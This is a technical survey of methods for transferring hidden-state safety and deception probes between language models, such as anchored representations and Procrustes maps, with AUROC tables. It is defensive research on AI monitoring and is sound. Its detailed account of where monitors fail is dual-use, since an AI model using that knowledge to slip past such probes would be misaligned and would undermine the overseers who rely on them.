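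Mag = (1/L) Σ ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖

Ang = (1/L) Σ ∠(h_l, h_{l+1}) / ∠(h₀, h_L)

Suppose a state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (0, 2). It turns by 45 degrees at each step and 90 degrees in total, so Ang is 45/90, or 0.5. The steps have lengths 1 and 1.41, which average 1.21, and the distance from start to end is 2.24, so Mag is 1.21/2.24, or about 0.54. Rotating all three states by 90 degrees changes neither number, and neither does doubling the states, because the scale cancels in the ratios.

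This keeps the feature unchanged in an equivalent copy of the same model, but a different model may process the same sentence along a different path. *N-GLARE* (2025), which uses such trajectories to evaluate safety, notes that features of this kind often depend heavily on one model and do not transfer to others.

### Comparison with trained probes

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and four models under the same conditions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA is an ordinary supervised probe on hidden states. ICR Probe combines attention weights with the updates each layer adds to the residual stream. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer.

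| Task | EigenScore | ICR Probe | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.708 | 0.780 |
| Summaries | 0.508 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.666 |
| Mathematics | 0.721 | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.833 |
| Science | 0.513 | 0.739 | 0.645 | 0.699 |
| Code | 0.721 | 0.653 | 0.638 | 0.712 |
| Tool use | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.832 | 0.932 |
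| Multilingual questions | 0.530 | 0.586 | 0.692 | 0.682 |

Across all four models and eight kinds of task, EigenScore beat SAPLMA in 4 of 32 cases, three of them in code. Part of the gap comes from labels, because SAPLMA learned from 60% of each dataset and EigenScore uses no labels. But perplexity doesn't use labels either, and on this model it beat EigenScore on every task except code. Perplexity depends only on the logits, so a change of coordinates that preserves the model's output doesn't change it. A developer who wants an invariant detector can therefore get a better one than EigenScore without looking at hidden states.

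The D-Score results are also modest. Its AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.670 on a dataset of factual errors, and between 0.573 and 0.615 on summaries. At a false alarm rate near 5%, it caught only 12% to 18% of the hallucinations. These figures use the best layer for each model. Raimondi and colleagues compared the D-Score only with other untrained scores, which it mostly beat, and left trained probes to future work.

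Work on ordinary probes suggests why features of a single text do poorly. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied matched pairs of correct and hallucinated answers in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952, and removing one direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. Matched pairs are probably easier to separate than real traffic. If the signal is a shift in one particular direction, a detector needs that direction. But a rotation can turn any direction into any other, so the spectrum of one text cannot distinguish a shift towards hallucination from an equally large shift towards, say, French. An invariant detector therefore needs a reference for that direction that rotates with the hidden state.

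### Relative representations

Anchors can mark it. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its cosine similarity to k anchors:

r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k))]

The toy hidden state (3, 1) has a cosine of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with the anchor (1, 0) and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the anchor (0, 2). Any rotation-invariant score can be computed from the inner products of the vectors, and the cosines keep all of that information except the vectors' lengths.

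The original purpose was to connect parts of separately trained networks without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists connections between models with different random initialisations, architectures and languages. All of these connections need matched data, such as the same text or its translation, so that each anchor has the same meaning in both models.

Invariance explains only part of this success. If model B is a rotated copy of model A, the cosines agree exactly. Two separately trained models are not rotated copies, so their cosines agree only if the angles between the same examples happen to be similar in both. This has to be tested experimentally, and the most extensive evidence on safety monitors comes from Bakker and Louizos.

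### One vector for the whole network

A relative representation of one layer still requires a choice of layer, and the best layer differs between models. Bakker and Louizos remove this choice by joining the hidden states of all L layers into one long vector:

g(x) = (h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x))

For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, g has 131,072 entries. The monitor's inputs are the angles between g(x) and the vectors of the anchors, found by taking the arccosine of

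cos θ = Σ h_l(x)·h_l(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖)

where the sum runs over the layers. The result always has one number per anchor, 300 or 600 in these experiments, so a probe from one model fits another model of any width and depth.

The sum contains only inner products within layers, so the angles do not change when the whole stream is rotated or rescaled, and would stay the same even if each layer were rotated differently. This extra invariance means the monitor cannot compute how far a state turns from one layer to the next, which would require inner products between layers.

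The layers also have unequal weight. Bakker and Louizos concatenate the layers' states without normalizing them, so a layer whose states are ten times as long as another's contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. Later states tend to be longer because each layer adds to the residual stream. The angle may therefore mostly reflect the later layers, to a degree that can differ between models.

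### Results within one model

For the safety tests, six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, labelled the answers, and the probes had to predict its labels from the hidden states. Anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on Toxic-chat. Standard linear probes reached 0.965 and 0.886, so replacing thousands of coordinates with 600 angles lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

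This small loss is not very surprising, because all 600 training prompts served as anchors and a linear probe whose training respects rotations is always a weighted sum of its training examples. The anchors don't exactly match the standard probes' training examples, because the anchors are states at the end of each prompt, while the probes were trained on averages over the answers.

The anchored probe scored higher than the standard probe, 0.818 against 0.779, at predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct. But the anchored probe used every layer and the standard probe used only one, so the improvement may not be due to anchoring.

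### Moving a probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos tested transfer by fitting a probe on one model, freezing it and applying it to another. The new model only has to process the anchor texts once, without labels. In the table, "direct" is the average over all source models. "Selected" is the result for the source model whose probe worked best on the other labelled models, chosen without using the target's labels. In the three question sets, the probe has to predict which of two options is correct.

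| Dataset | Standard, same model | Anchored, same model | Direct transfer | Selected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

These results are substantial for probes trained without labels from the target model. A control shows that matching model sizes alone would not produce them. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and depth, so a standard probe trained on one can run on the other. Standard probes moved between them had an average AUROC of 0.480 on the question sets, while anchored probes reached 0.940.

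Bakker and Louizos summarize transfer as the share of above-chance performance that remains:

(AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC on the same model − 0.5)

With selected sources, this averaged at least 85% in each group of tasks. For the safety datasets, it averaged 81% on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat, and with direct transfer the average fell to about 77%.

The losses are larger at a threshold that gives 10% false alarms. Anchored probes then caught 82.0% of unsafe BeaverTails answers on their own model, compared with 55.4% after direct transfer and 63.5% with a selected source. The figures for Toxic-chat were 65.9%, 47.7% and 53.0%. The BeaverTails numbers are noisy because only 2% of one model's answers were unsafe, or about four examples in a test set of 200.

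Transfer failed most clearly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, mostly because of one target, Llama 3.2 3B. No probe from the other five models worked on it, although a probe trained on the model itself did. Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate model on this dataset, with 55.8% of its answers correct. Across all the question sets, transfer worked better on more accurate targets, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

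The transferred probes may mostly detect which option the model is about to choose, and how confidently, rather than which one is true. Probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly. If each option is correct equally often, a detector based only on the model's choice would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy, which averaged 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The observed AUROC of 0.725 is not much higher. A monitor meant to catch a model giving an answer it represents internally as false must detect truth separately from the model's choice.

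Results on models outside the original six varied widely. On Toxic-chat, transfer reached 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B but only 0.669 for gpt-oss-20b. For maths, transfer to gpt-oss-20b was near chance at 0.524, though a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. Transfer also depended on direction. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was at chance.

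### After fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also tested what happens when a developer updates a model after fitting the probe. The probes had to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar. For the update, two Qwen2.5 models were trained on 256 or 512 examples of answers and refusals using LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small adjustments to the weights. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points of 0.01. The six-layer version combines six layers in one probe, while the other columns average the results of separate probes on each of those layers. "New anchors" means that the updated model processed the anchor texts again.

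| Model, examples | Standard | Six layers, old anchors | Six layers, new anchors | One layer, old anchors | One layer, new anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 | −6.8 | −4.0 |
| 3B, 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −6.5 | −4.0 | −2.6 |
| 7B, 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −13.0 | −6.7 |
| 7B, 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −6.5 | −3.3 |

The six-layer anchored probes lost much less than the standard ones, but single-layer anchored probes that kept their old anchors did worse than standard probes on the 7B model.

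The best results should not be credited to basis independence. An anchored score is invariant only if the anchors undergo the same change of basis as the hidden state, so a monitor that keeps its old anchors loses this invariance. Yet for the six-layer probes, old anchors worked about as well as new ones or better. A likely reason is that light fine-tuning barely rotates the residual stream, so there is little to correct, and recomputing the anchors only adds their changes to those of the input. Combining six layers may also explain part of the advantage over standard probes.

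A comparison of angles and cosines supports this reading. On the 3B model, six-layer probes with old anchors lost 6.3 to 6.9 points when they used cosines, but 3.3 to 3.6 when they used angles. Invariance cannot explain this difference, because angles and cosines determine each other and so contain the same information and are invariant under the same group.

### A deception probe for three model families

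Nyoma used relative representations to test whether a probe for lies transfers between three models from different families, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model processed the same 48 neutral anchor prompts. The probe's inputs were cosines with the anchor activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, standardized separately for each model. The data were honest and false answers about 24 facts, and the false answers were again part of a story.

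Probes from one family detected lies in another with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933. Nyoma then also changed the kind of lie, training on stories and testing on a bluffing game, or the reverse. The average fell to 0.821, which is still far above chance and suggests that the probes do not depend only on the wording of one template.

The prompt-length control padded honest prompts to the length of the lie prompts. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfers involving Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Because Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, Nyoma leaves unresolved whether the original probe had relied on length or the padding itself caused the failure.

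In another test, on Qwen, a probe trained on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were the same length. This test is better controlled, but it involves only one model, so it provides no evidence about changes of coordinates. In all of these tests, the prompt told the model to deceive, so a probe could succeed by recognizing that instruction. Such a probe would not help with a model that deceives on its own initiative.

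### The dependence on anchors

With anchors, the probe no longer depends on the axes, but it does depend on a set of examples. It has one weight per anchor, so the anchors must be in a known order. When Bakker and Louizos shuffled all the anchors on the target model, the average AUROC on BeaverTails fell from 0.812 to 0.524. Replacing the anchors with other texts would also make the old weights meaningless and would usually change which part of the hidden state the monitor can measure.

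Probes can still transfer when most anchors are matched incorrectly between models. In one test, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to recover them using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes transferred with these matches scored 0.790, against 0.832 with the true identities and 0.548 with random ones. Apparently, an anchor can replace another that has a similar position among the examples.

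An anchor set drawn from one kind of text may also describe another kind poorly. Within a single model, anchored probes transferred from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails with an AUROC of 0.855. In the other direction their AUROC was only 0.702, slightly below the 0.727 of standard probes. Toxic-chat's real conversations were a little farther from the nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails examples were from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. When the probes were transferred across models as well as datasets, drawing half the anchors from each dataset made the results in the two directions more equal but lowered the average AUROC with selected sources from 0.750 to 0.704.

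Adding anchors does not reliably improve transfer. In principle, more anchors reveal more of the hidden state, but they also give the probe more ways to rely on relations that exist only in the source model. On TruthfulQA, transfer was slightly better with 100 anchors (0.759) than with 400 (0.727). In another test, on BeaverTails, a small neural probe predicted whether a model would judge its own answer safe, and going from 300 to 600 anchors reduced its transfer AUROC from 0.890 to 0.734.

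Moschella and colleagues left open the choice of anchors and similarity function. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) revises both. A whitened inner product can stay the same under every invertible linear map if the operator recomputes the covariance in each model, but it amplifies weak directions, as a whitened probe does. Learned anchors could cover the relevant inputs better than random ones, but they may overfit to the models the developer used to learn them. An operator who has run the same texts through both models can instead fit a Procrustes map, the rotation that best aligns the two sets of hidden states. This method has outperformed anchors in a direct comparison.

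## Carrying a monitor to another model by fitting a coordinate map

An anchored monitor avoids the change of coordinates by using only comparisons with reference examples. The alternative is to keep the old probe, estimate the change of coordinates and correct for it. Both methods need texts that both models have processed, but neither needs labels.

Let a₁, …, a_n be the hidden states of n sentences in the source model A, on which the developers trained the probe, and let b₁, …, b_n be the states of the same sentences in the target model B. We first subtract each model's average state. If B were a rotated copy of A, one rotation R would give bᵢ = Raᵢ for every sentence. Real models are not exact copies, so we look for the rotation, with reflection allowed, that minimizes the total squared error

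Σ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖²

This is the Procrustes map.

### Fitting the rotation

The singular value decomposition gives the answer in three steps:

1. Expand the squares. A rotation preserves length, so only the term −2Σ bᵢ·Raᵢ depends on R. We therefore want to maximize Σ bᵢ·Raᵢ, which equals tr(RᵀM) for the matrix M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ.
2. Decompose M as PSTᵀ, where P and T are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries sⱼ ≥ 0. Then tr(RᵀM) = Σ sⱼzⱼⱼ, where Z = TᵀRᵀP.
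3. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z = I, which means R = PTᵀ.

The quarter turn of the toy network took the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Without centring, M has the rows (0, −4) and (1, 0). Its decomposition has S = diag(1, 4) and T = I, and PTᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so the fit recovers the quarter turn exactly.

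To score a hidden state h of model B, we convert it to A's coordinates and apply the old probe. If m_A and m_B are the average states and the old probe has weights w and constant β, the score is

w·(Rᵀ(h − m_B) + m_A) + β = (Rw)·h + constant

The operator computes Rw once, and afterwards the monitor is an ordinary linear probe on B. With 4,096 coordinates it takes up 16 KB.

The method is the same if the two models have different widths, except that R is rectangular. The number of sentences is a bigger limitation, because the centred activations of 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions and the map drops any part of the probe outside them.

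Researchers fitted maps between networks before they applied them to safety monitors. In model stitching, which began with image models, a fitted layer joins parts of two networks. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) fitted affine maps from small language models to larger ones of the same family and used them to transfer steering vectors. In one example, a vector mapped from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made a 9-billion-parameter one write about dogs.

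McCann needed only a rotation to transfer a sparse autoencoder between small Pythia models that differed in their random initialization. Without the rotation, an autoencoder from one model reconstructed another's hidden states worse than a constant guess would. After a single Procrustes fit to find the rotation, its explained variance was within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieved on the model it was trained on.

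### Rotations against more flexible maps

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested how well such maps carry probes between models of different families. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of source and target, they fitted a map on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The probes read activations at the last token of a prompt, 60% of the way through the network.

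The probes had four tasks: telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (hh-rlhf), unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound dangerous (XSTest), true answers from false ones (TruthfulQA), and hard maths problems from easy ones (MATH-500).

Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with five alternatives. The whitened rotation equalizes the variances before it rotates. Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalizes large entries, and kernel ridge is a nonlinear version. The other two use neural networks, one on its own and one as a correction to the rotation. In the table, "fit" is the average cosine between the mapped state and the actual state on sentences held out from fitting. The other columns give the median AUROC of mean-difference probes over the 30 pairs.

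| Map | Fit | hh-rlhf | XSTest | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.967 | 0.934 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.846 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.66 | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.853 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.694 | 0.721 | 0.812 |
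| Kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.966 | 0.892 | 0.746 | 0.751 | 0.827 |

Although the rotation fitted the sentences worst, it carried the probes best on every task. With 20,000 sentences, it still reached 0.891, compared with 0.849 to 0.875 for the four alternatives that Alpman and Altun also ran at that size, so a shortage of sentences does not explain the result. The 30 pairs are far from independent tests because they share six models, but the rotation kept its advantage over each alternative when Alpman and Altun resampled the source and target models.

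### Why a closer fit transfers worse

A map that minimizes its error on ordinary sentences tends to shrink the directions in which those sentences vary little. Suppose A's states have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1 across ordinary sentences, and B's states are the same plus independent noise with a variance of 10 in each coordinate. The best rotation leaves both coordinates alone, and its mean squared error is 10 + 10 = 20. The best linear prediction of A's state multiplies each of B's coordinates by

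variance / (variance + noise)

which is 100/110 = 0.91 for the first and 1/11 = 0.09 for the second. This halves the error to 10.

Suppose that harmful prompts are 10 higher than harmless ones in both coordinates, and that both classes are Gaussian with the variances above. The mean-difference probe then has weights (1, 1). The rotation leaves these weights unchanged, and the probe's AUROC on B is 0.90. The regression changes them to (0.91, 0.09), and the AUROC falls to 0.77. It gives the second coordinate little weight because that coordinate contributes almost nothing to predicting ordinary sentences, even though it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones better than the first does.

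Alpman and Altun found this pattern in their models. With 20,000 sentences, the quarter of directions with the most variance contained 97.3% of the variance. About 20% of the squared weight of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of that of the MATH-500 probe lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. The carried probe had an average cosine of 0.43 with the target's own mean difference after a rotation, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 after the other maps.

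Shrinking every direction equally multiplies all scores by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. When Alpman and Altun added one such factor to the rotation, it closed over 40% of the gap in explained variance without changing any AUROC. The whitened rotation has the opposite problem to ridge regression, because it amplifies the weak directions, where separately trained models agree least.

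### Which probes transfer best

The choice of probe matters as much as the choice of map. Like Sadeghi and Becker, Alpman and Altun varied the probe between the linear discriminant and the mean difference, here with the formula

w = ((1 − γ)Σ + γτI)⁻¹Δμ

where τ is again the average variance per coordinate. At γ = 1 the covariance drops out. The table gives the AUROC after transfer for 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models. The numbers in brackets are for the same type of probe trained on the target itself.

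| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 (0.965) | 0.973 (0.980) | 0.978 (0.980) |
| XSTest | 0.866 (0.916) | 0.930 (0.957) | 0.970 (0.976) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 (0.853) | 0.813 (0.931) | 0.824 (0.873) |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 (0.736) | 0.669 (0.778) | 0.776 (0.787) |

The plain mean difference transferred best on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 1 made the probe worse on its own model and slightly better on others, so a developer who tunes a probe on the source model may choose one that transfers less well. Logistic regression with a penalty tuned on the source showed this problem, reaching 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on MATH-500.

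One reason is that the discriminant amplifies weak directions, which match poorly between models. Another is that these directions are hard to estimate from limited data. When Alpman and Altun trained near-discriminant probes (γ = 0.3) on two halves of the same data, the cosine between the two probes was at most 0.18, compared with at least 0.78 for mean differences.

The advantage of mean differences over logistic regression did not shrink on any of the four tasks as the training set grew, contrary to Alpman and Altun's prediction. On TruthfulQA, with γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 labelled examples raised a probe's AUROC on its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered its AUROC after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe apparently learned details of the source model from the extra examples.

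Mean differences are not always the better choice. When probes had to detect prompt injections (malicious instructions planted in a prompt) in a dataset they weren't trained on, logistic regression scored 0.835 and the mean difference scored 0.781.

A carried probe can also work well when it points in a very different direction from the target's own probe. On MATH-500, the cosine between the two was about 0.13, yet the carried probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

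At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on XSTest, carried mean-difference probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts. The target model's own probes caught 86%, and carried logistic probes caught 51%. The operator has to set that threshold on similar harmless prompts. When Alpman and Altun set it on harmless prompts from another dataset, the carried probes wrongly flagged 31% of the safe prompts. The target's own probes wrongly flagged 27%, so the change of model was not the main cause of the false alarms.

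### Rotations against anchors

Alpman and Altun also rebuilt the multi-layer anchored monitor of Bakker and Louizos, using the same 600 sentences as anchors. With logistic probes, the anchored monitor's AUROC after transfer was 0.712 across the four tasks, compared with 0.820 for rotations. With mean differences, the scores were 0.706 and 0.878. Normalizing each layer's states before joining them raised the anchored logistic result to 0.735, which suggests that the states' unequal lengths across layers were part of the problem. The anchored monitor also needs access to every layer and 148 MB of storage for its anchors.

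The comparison is less favourable to anchors than Bakker and Louizos's own experiments because it uses neutral sentences as anchors, whereas they used training prompts from the monitored task. Neutral sentences provide less information about the directions that matter for the task.

Rotations also work better when fitted on more suitable sentences. Replacing SQuAD with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the mean-difference result on prompt injections from 0.781 to 0.887, but made little difference to the four main tasks. Using unlabelled text from the same domains as those four tasks raised their average from 0.878 to 0.902.

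### When transfer is worth it

Retraining is often a simple alternative to transfer. On XSTest, a carried mean-difference probe did about as well as a probe trained on the target model with four or fewer labelled examples. Matching the carried probe took about 20 examples on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available, and transfer when the texts have been deleted or cannot be shared.

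Transfer was also much weaker when the label depended on what the target model does. In a sycophancy test, the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC fell from 0.82 on the probe's own model to 0.62 after transfer for logistic probes, and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes.

Part of this loss would remain even with a perfect coordinate map, because two models can react differently to the same prompt. On prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' own answers, the models behaved alike only 70% of the time, and these differences in behaviour accounted for almost all of the loss for mean-difference probes. Over the whole test set, they accounted for about a third.

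### Rotations or all invertible maps

Each way of fitting a map, like each way of training a probe, respects certain changes of coordinates. Procrustes respects rotations, reflections and shifts. Least squares without a penalty respects all of Aff(d), and so does a whitened rotation if the covariances are exact. Alpman and Altun found that least squares and the whitened rotation transferred worse than the plain Procrustes rotation, even though they respect more changes of coordinates. Their versions of both methods included some regularization, so they respected Aff(d) only approximately.

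This is a practical reason to use O(d) as the working symmetry. O(d) also fits the residual stream, where RMSNorm allows rotations but not general stretches. But this does not show that models from different families are rotated copies of each other. With 20,000 sentences, a rotation with one scale factor explained 41% of the variance in held-out sentences, while ridge regression explained 66%. The maps between McCann's models were much closer to pure rotations, but those models shared an architecture and training data. Between families, restricting the map to O(d) probably helps mainly by stopping it from discarding weak directions.

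Lee and Kondor report the opposite ranking. They carried five probes from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version, using maps fitted on 76,000 rows of text. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.864 with ridge regression and 0.744 with Procrustes.

The choice of text may explain much of the disagreement. Lee and Kondor fitted their map on text from the probes' training sets, which resembled the test prompts. A direction that is weak in such text is also weak in the monitored inputs, so shrinking it does little damage. When they fitted the map on movie reviews alone, the sentiment probe still scored 0.966, but the toxicity probe fell to 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe, which detects attempts to get around a model's safety training, fell to 0.523.

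One of Alpman and Altun's tests also suggests this. They used ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's hidden state. Ridge regression did 0.034 worse than a rotation when they fitted both on SQuAD, 0.013 worse on the mixed text and no worse on text from the tasks' own domains. The type of probe may also matter, because Lee and Kondor used logistic regression, and with logistic probes Alpman and Altun's rotation was only 0.01 ahead of ridge regression.

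A rotation is therefore the better choice for a developer who has only neutral text. If the developer has plenty of text that resembles the monitored traffic, a general linear map may work as well or better.

### The probe-visible quotient

A Procrustes map is fitted to match the whole hidden state, but a bank of probes uses only part of it. Lee and Kondor therefore remove the probe-invisible subspace K, the directions on which every probe in the bank gives zero. In the resulting probe-visible quotient, two hidden states are the same point if their difference lies in K. For example, if no probe depends on the third coordinate, (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2) are the same point. The quotient has as many dimensions as there are linearly independent probes, so 11 such probes reduce a hidden state with 3,584 coordinates to 11 numbers.

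Lee and Kondor prove that two models share this quotient if they realize the same concepts. This means that every score which a weighted sum of A's probes assigns to the inputs is also the score of some weighted sum of B's probes, and the reverse. They also assume that no nonzero probe in either space gives zero on every input. In outline:

1. Choose concepts c₁, …, c_k, which are functions of the input x, so that every score in the shared family is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way.
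2. In model A, exactly one probe wᵢ produces each concept cᵢ. If there were two, their difference would be a nonzero probe that gives zero on every input. In the same way, B has exactly one probe uᵢ for each concept.
3. Send each hidden state h of A to the list (w₁·h, …, w_k·h). Two states have the same list exactly when their difference lies in K. The wᵢ are linearly independent, so every list of k numbers occurs. The lists are therefore coordinates for A's quotient.
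4. The uᵢ give coordinates for B's quotient in the same way. Input x has the list (c₁(x), …, c_k(x)) in both models, so matching equal lists identifies the two quotients.

The models can have different widths and can differ in every direction that the probes ignore. However, the theorem assumes that the same concepts are linearly readable in both models, which has to be tested empirically. If the concepts agree only approximately, the error in the quotient is at most δ/σ, where δ measures the disagreement and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the matrix of A's probe weights. Near-duplicate probes can make σ very small, which weakens the bound.

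In practice, Lee and Kondor discard such tiny singular values, so duplicate probes hurt only when they replace independent ones. Replacing three quarters of a five-probe bank with near-copies lowered the average AUROC on Qwen2.5 3B from 0.897 to 0.855. Adding near-copies to the full bank had no effect.

### From Qwen to Mistral

For the main safety test, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5 7B. They used unlabelled text to fit a ridge regression from each target model's hidden states to the 11 quotient coordinates. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes. The untrained network has Qwen's architecture but random weights.

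| Concept | Qwen 7B (source) | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Transfer to Mistral ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking to 0.97 for sentiment, which is not a safety concept. Lee and Kondor call this partial portability and recommend validating each monitor before use.

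For toxicity on Mistral, the carried probe beat the 0.912 reached by probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target. This suggests that transfer is worth far more than the 57 labelled examples or fewer that Alpman and Altun estimated. The difference may be partly because their comparison included mean-difference probes, which need few labels.

Lee and Kondor also used the carried bank to choose among a model's answers. Each target wrote eight answers to every prompt, and they kept the one that the bank scored as least risky, or substituted a refusal if all eight scored too high. The share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen 3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. With this selection, the models refused 5% to 6% of harmless prompts.

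Ridge regression fits each output separately, so predicting the whole source state and then projecting it onto the quotient gives the same result as predicting the quotient directly. The two methods are equivalent for every probe in the bank, and they scored the same in Lee and Kondor's tests, so the quotient is not why these transfers work. The methods differ only for probes outside the bank.

### The in-span fraction as a coverage check

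For a new probe w, Lee and Kondor compute the in-span fraction, the share of its squared length that lies in the span of the bank:

in-span fraction = ‖Ew‖² / ‖w‖²

The rows of E are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the bank's weights. If the bank's weights span the first two of three axes, the probe (1, 2, 2) has an in-span fraction of (1 + 4)/9, or 0.56. The calculation needs no labels and no data from the target model.

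Rotations leave the fraction unchanged, but other invertible maps can change it. If we double the third coordinate of every hidden state, the equivalent probe is (1, 2, 1), which gives the same scores as before, but its in-span fraction rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. Only a fraction of exactly 1, meaning complete coverage, stays the same under every map in GL(d). The measure is therefore basis-independent only under O(d), whereas Lee and Kondor take Aff(d) as the symmetry that probes should respect.

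The test of the measure used a bank of eight probes that left out three concepts. The table compares the quotient with a full map, which predicts the whole source state.

| Concept left out | In-span fraction | Full map, Qwen 3B | Quotient, Qwen 3B | Full map, Mistral | Quotient, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.952 | 0.681 | 0.929 | 0.677 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.020 | 0.872 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.777 |
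| Harmful overall | 0.124 | 0.770 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.719 |

The full map carried all three probes, and each performed worse through the quotient. In a larger test with 21 concepts, Lee and Kondor accepted a probe only if its in-span fraction was at least 0.05. The accepted probes scored 1 to 3 points of AUROC lower through the quotient than through the full map with the 11-probe bank, and 4 to 7 points lower with a bank of five.

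The rule also rejected five concepts for which the full map reached at least 0.75 on every target. Lee and Kondor call these "silent failures", but the monitors worked, so it is unclear why rejecting these concepts would be a benefit.

Lee and Kondor respond that an operator without target labels cannot know whether the transferred probes work. The full map produces a score for any probe, but the procedure doesn't indicate which scores to trust. The quotient restricts each monitor to directions that the bank covers, which they consider worth losing a few points of AUROC. They describe the in-span fraction as an imperfect warning sign.

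This answer depends on a low in-span fraction predicting that the full map will fail, which the evidence doesn't establish. Across 18 concepts, the fraction correlated at 0.74 to 0.80 with the AUROC after transfer through the quotient, which deletes whatever lies outside the span. But Lee and Kondor note that the relationship need not hold for the full map. The check would also have passed the weakest monitor in the Mistral test, the jailbreaking probe, because that probe belonged to the bank and so had complete coverage.

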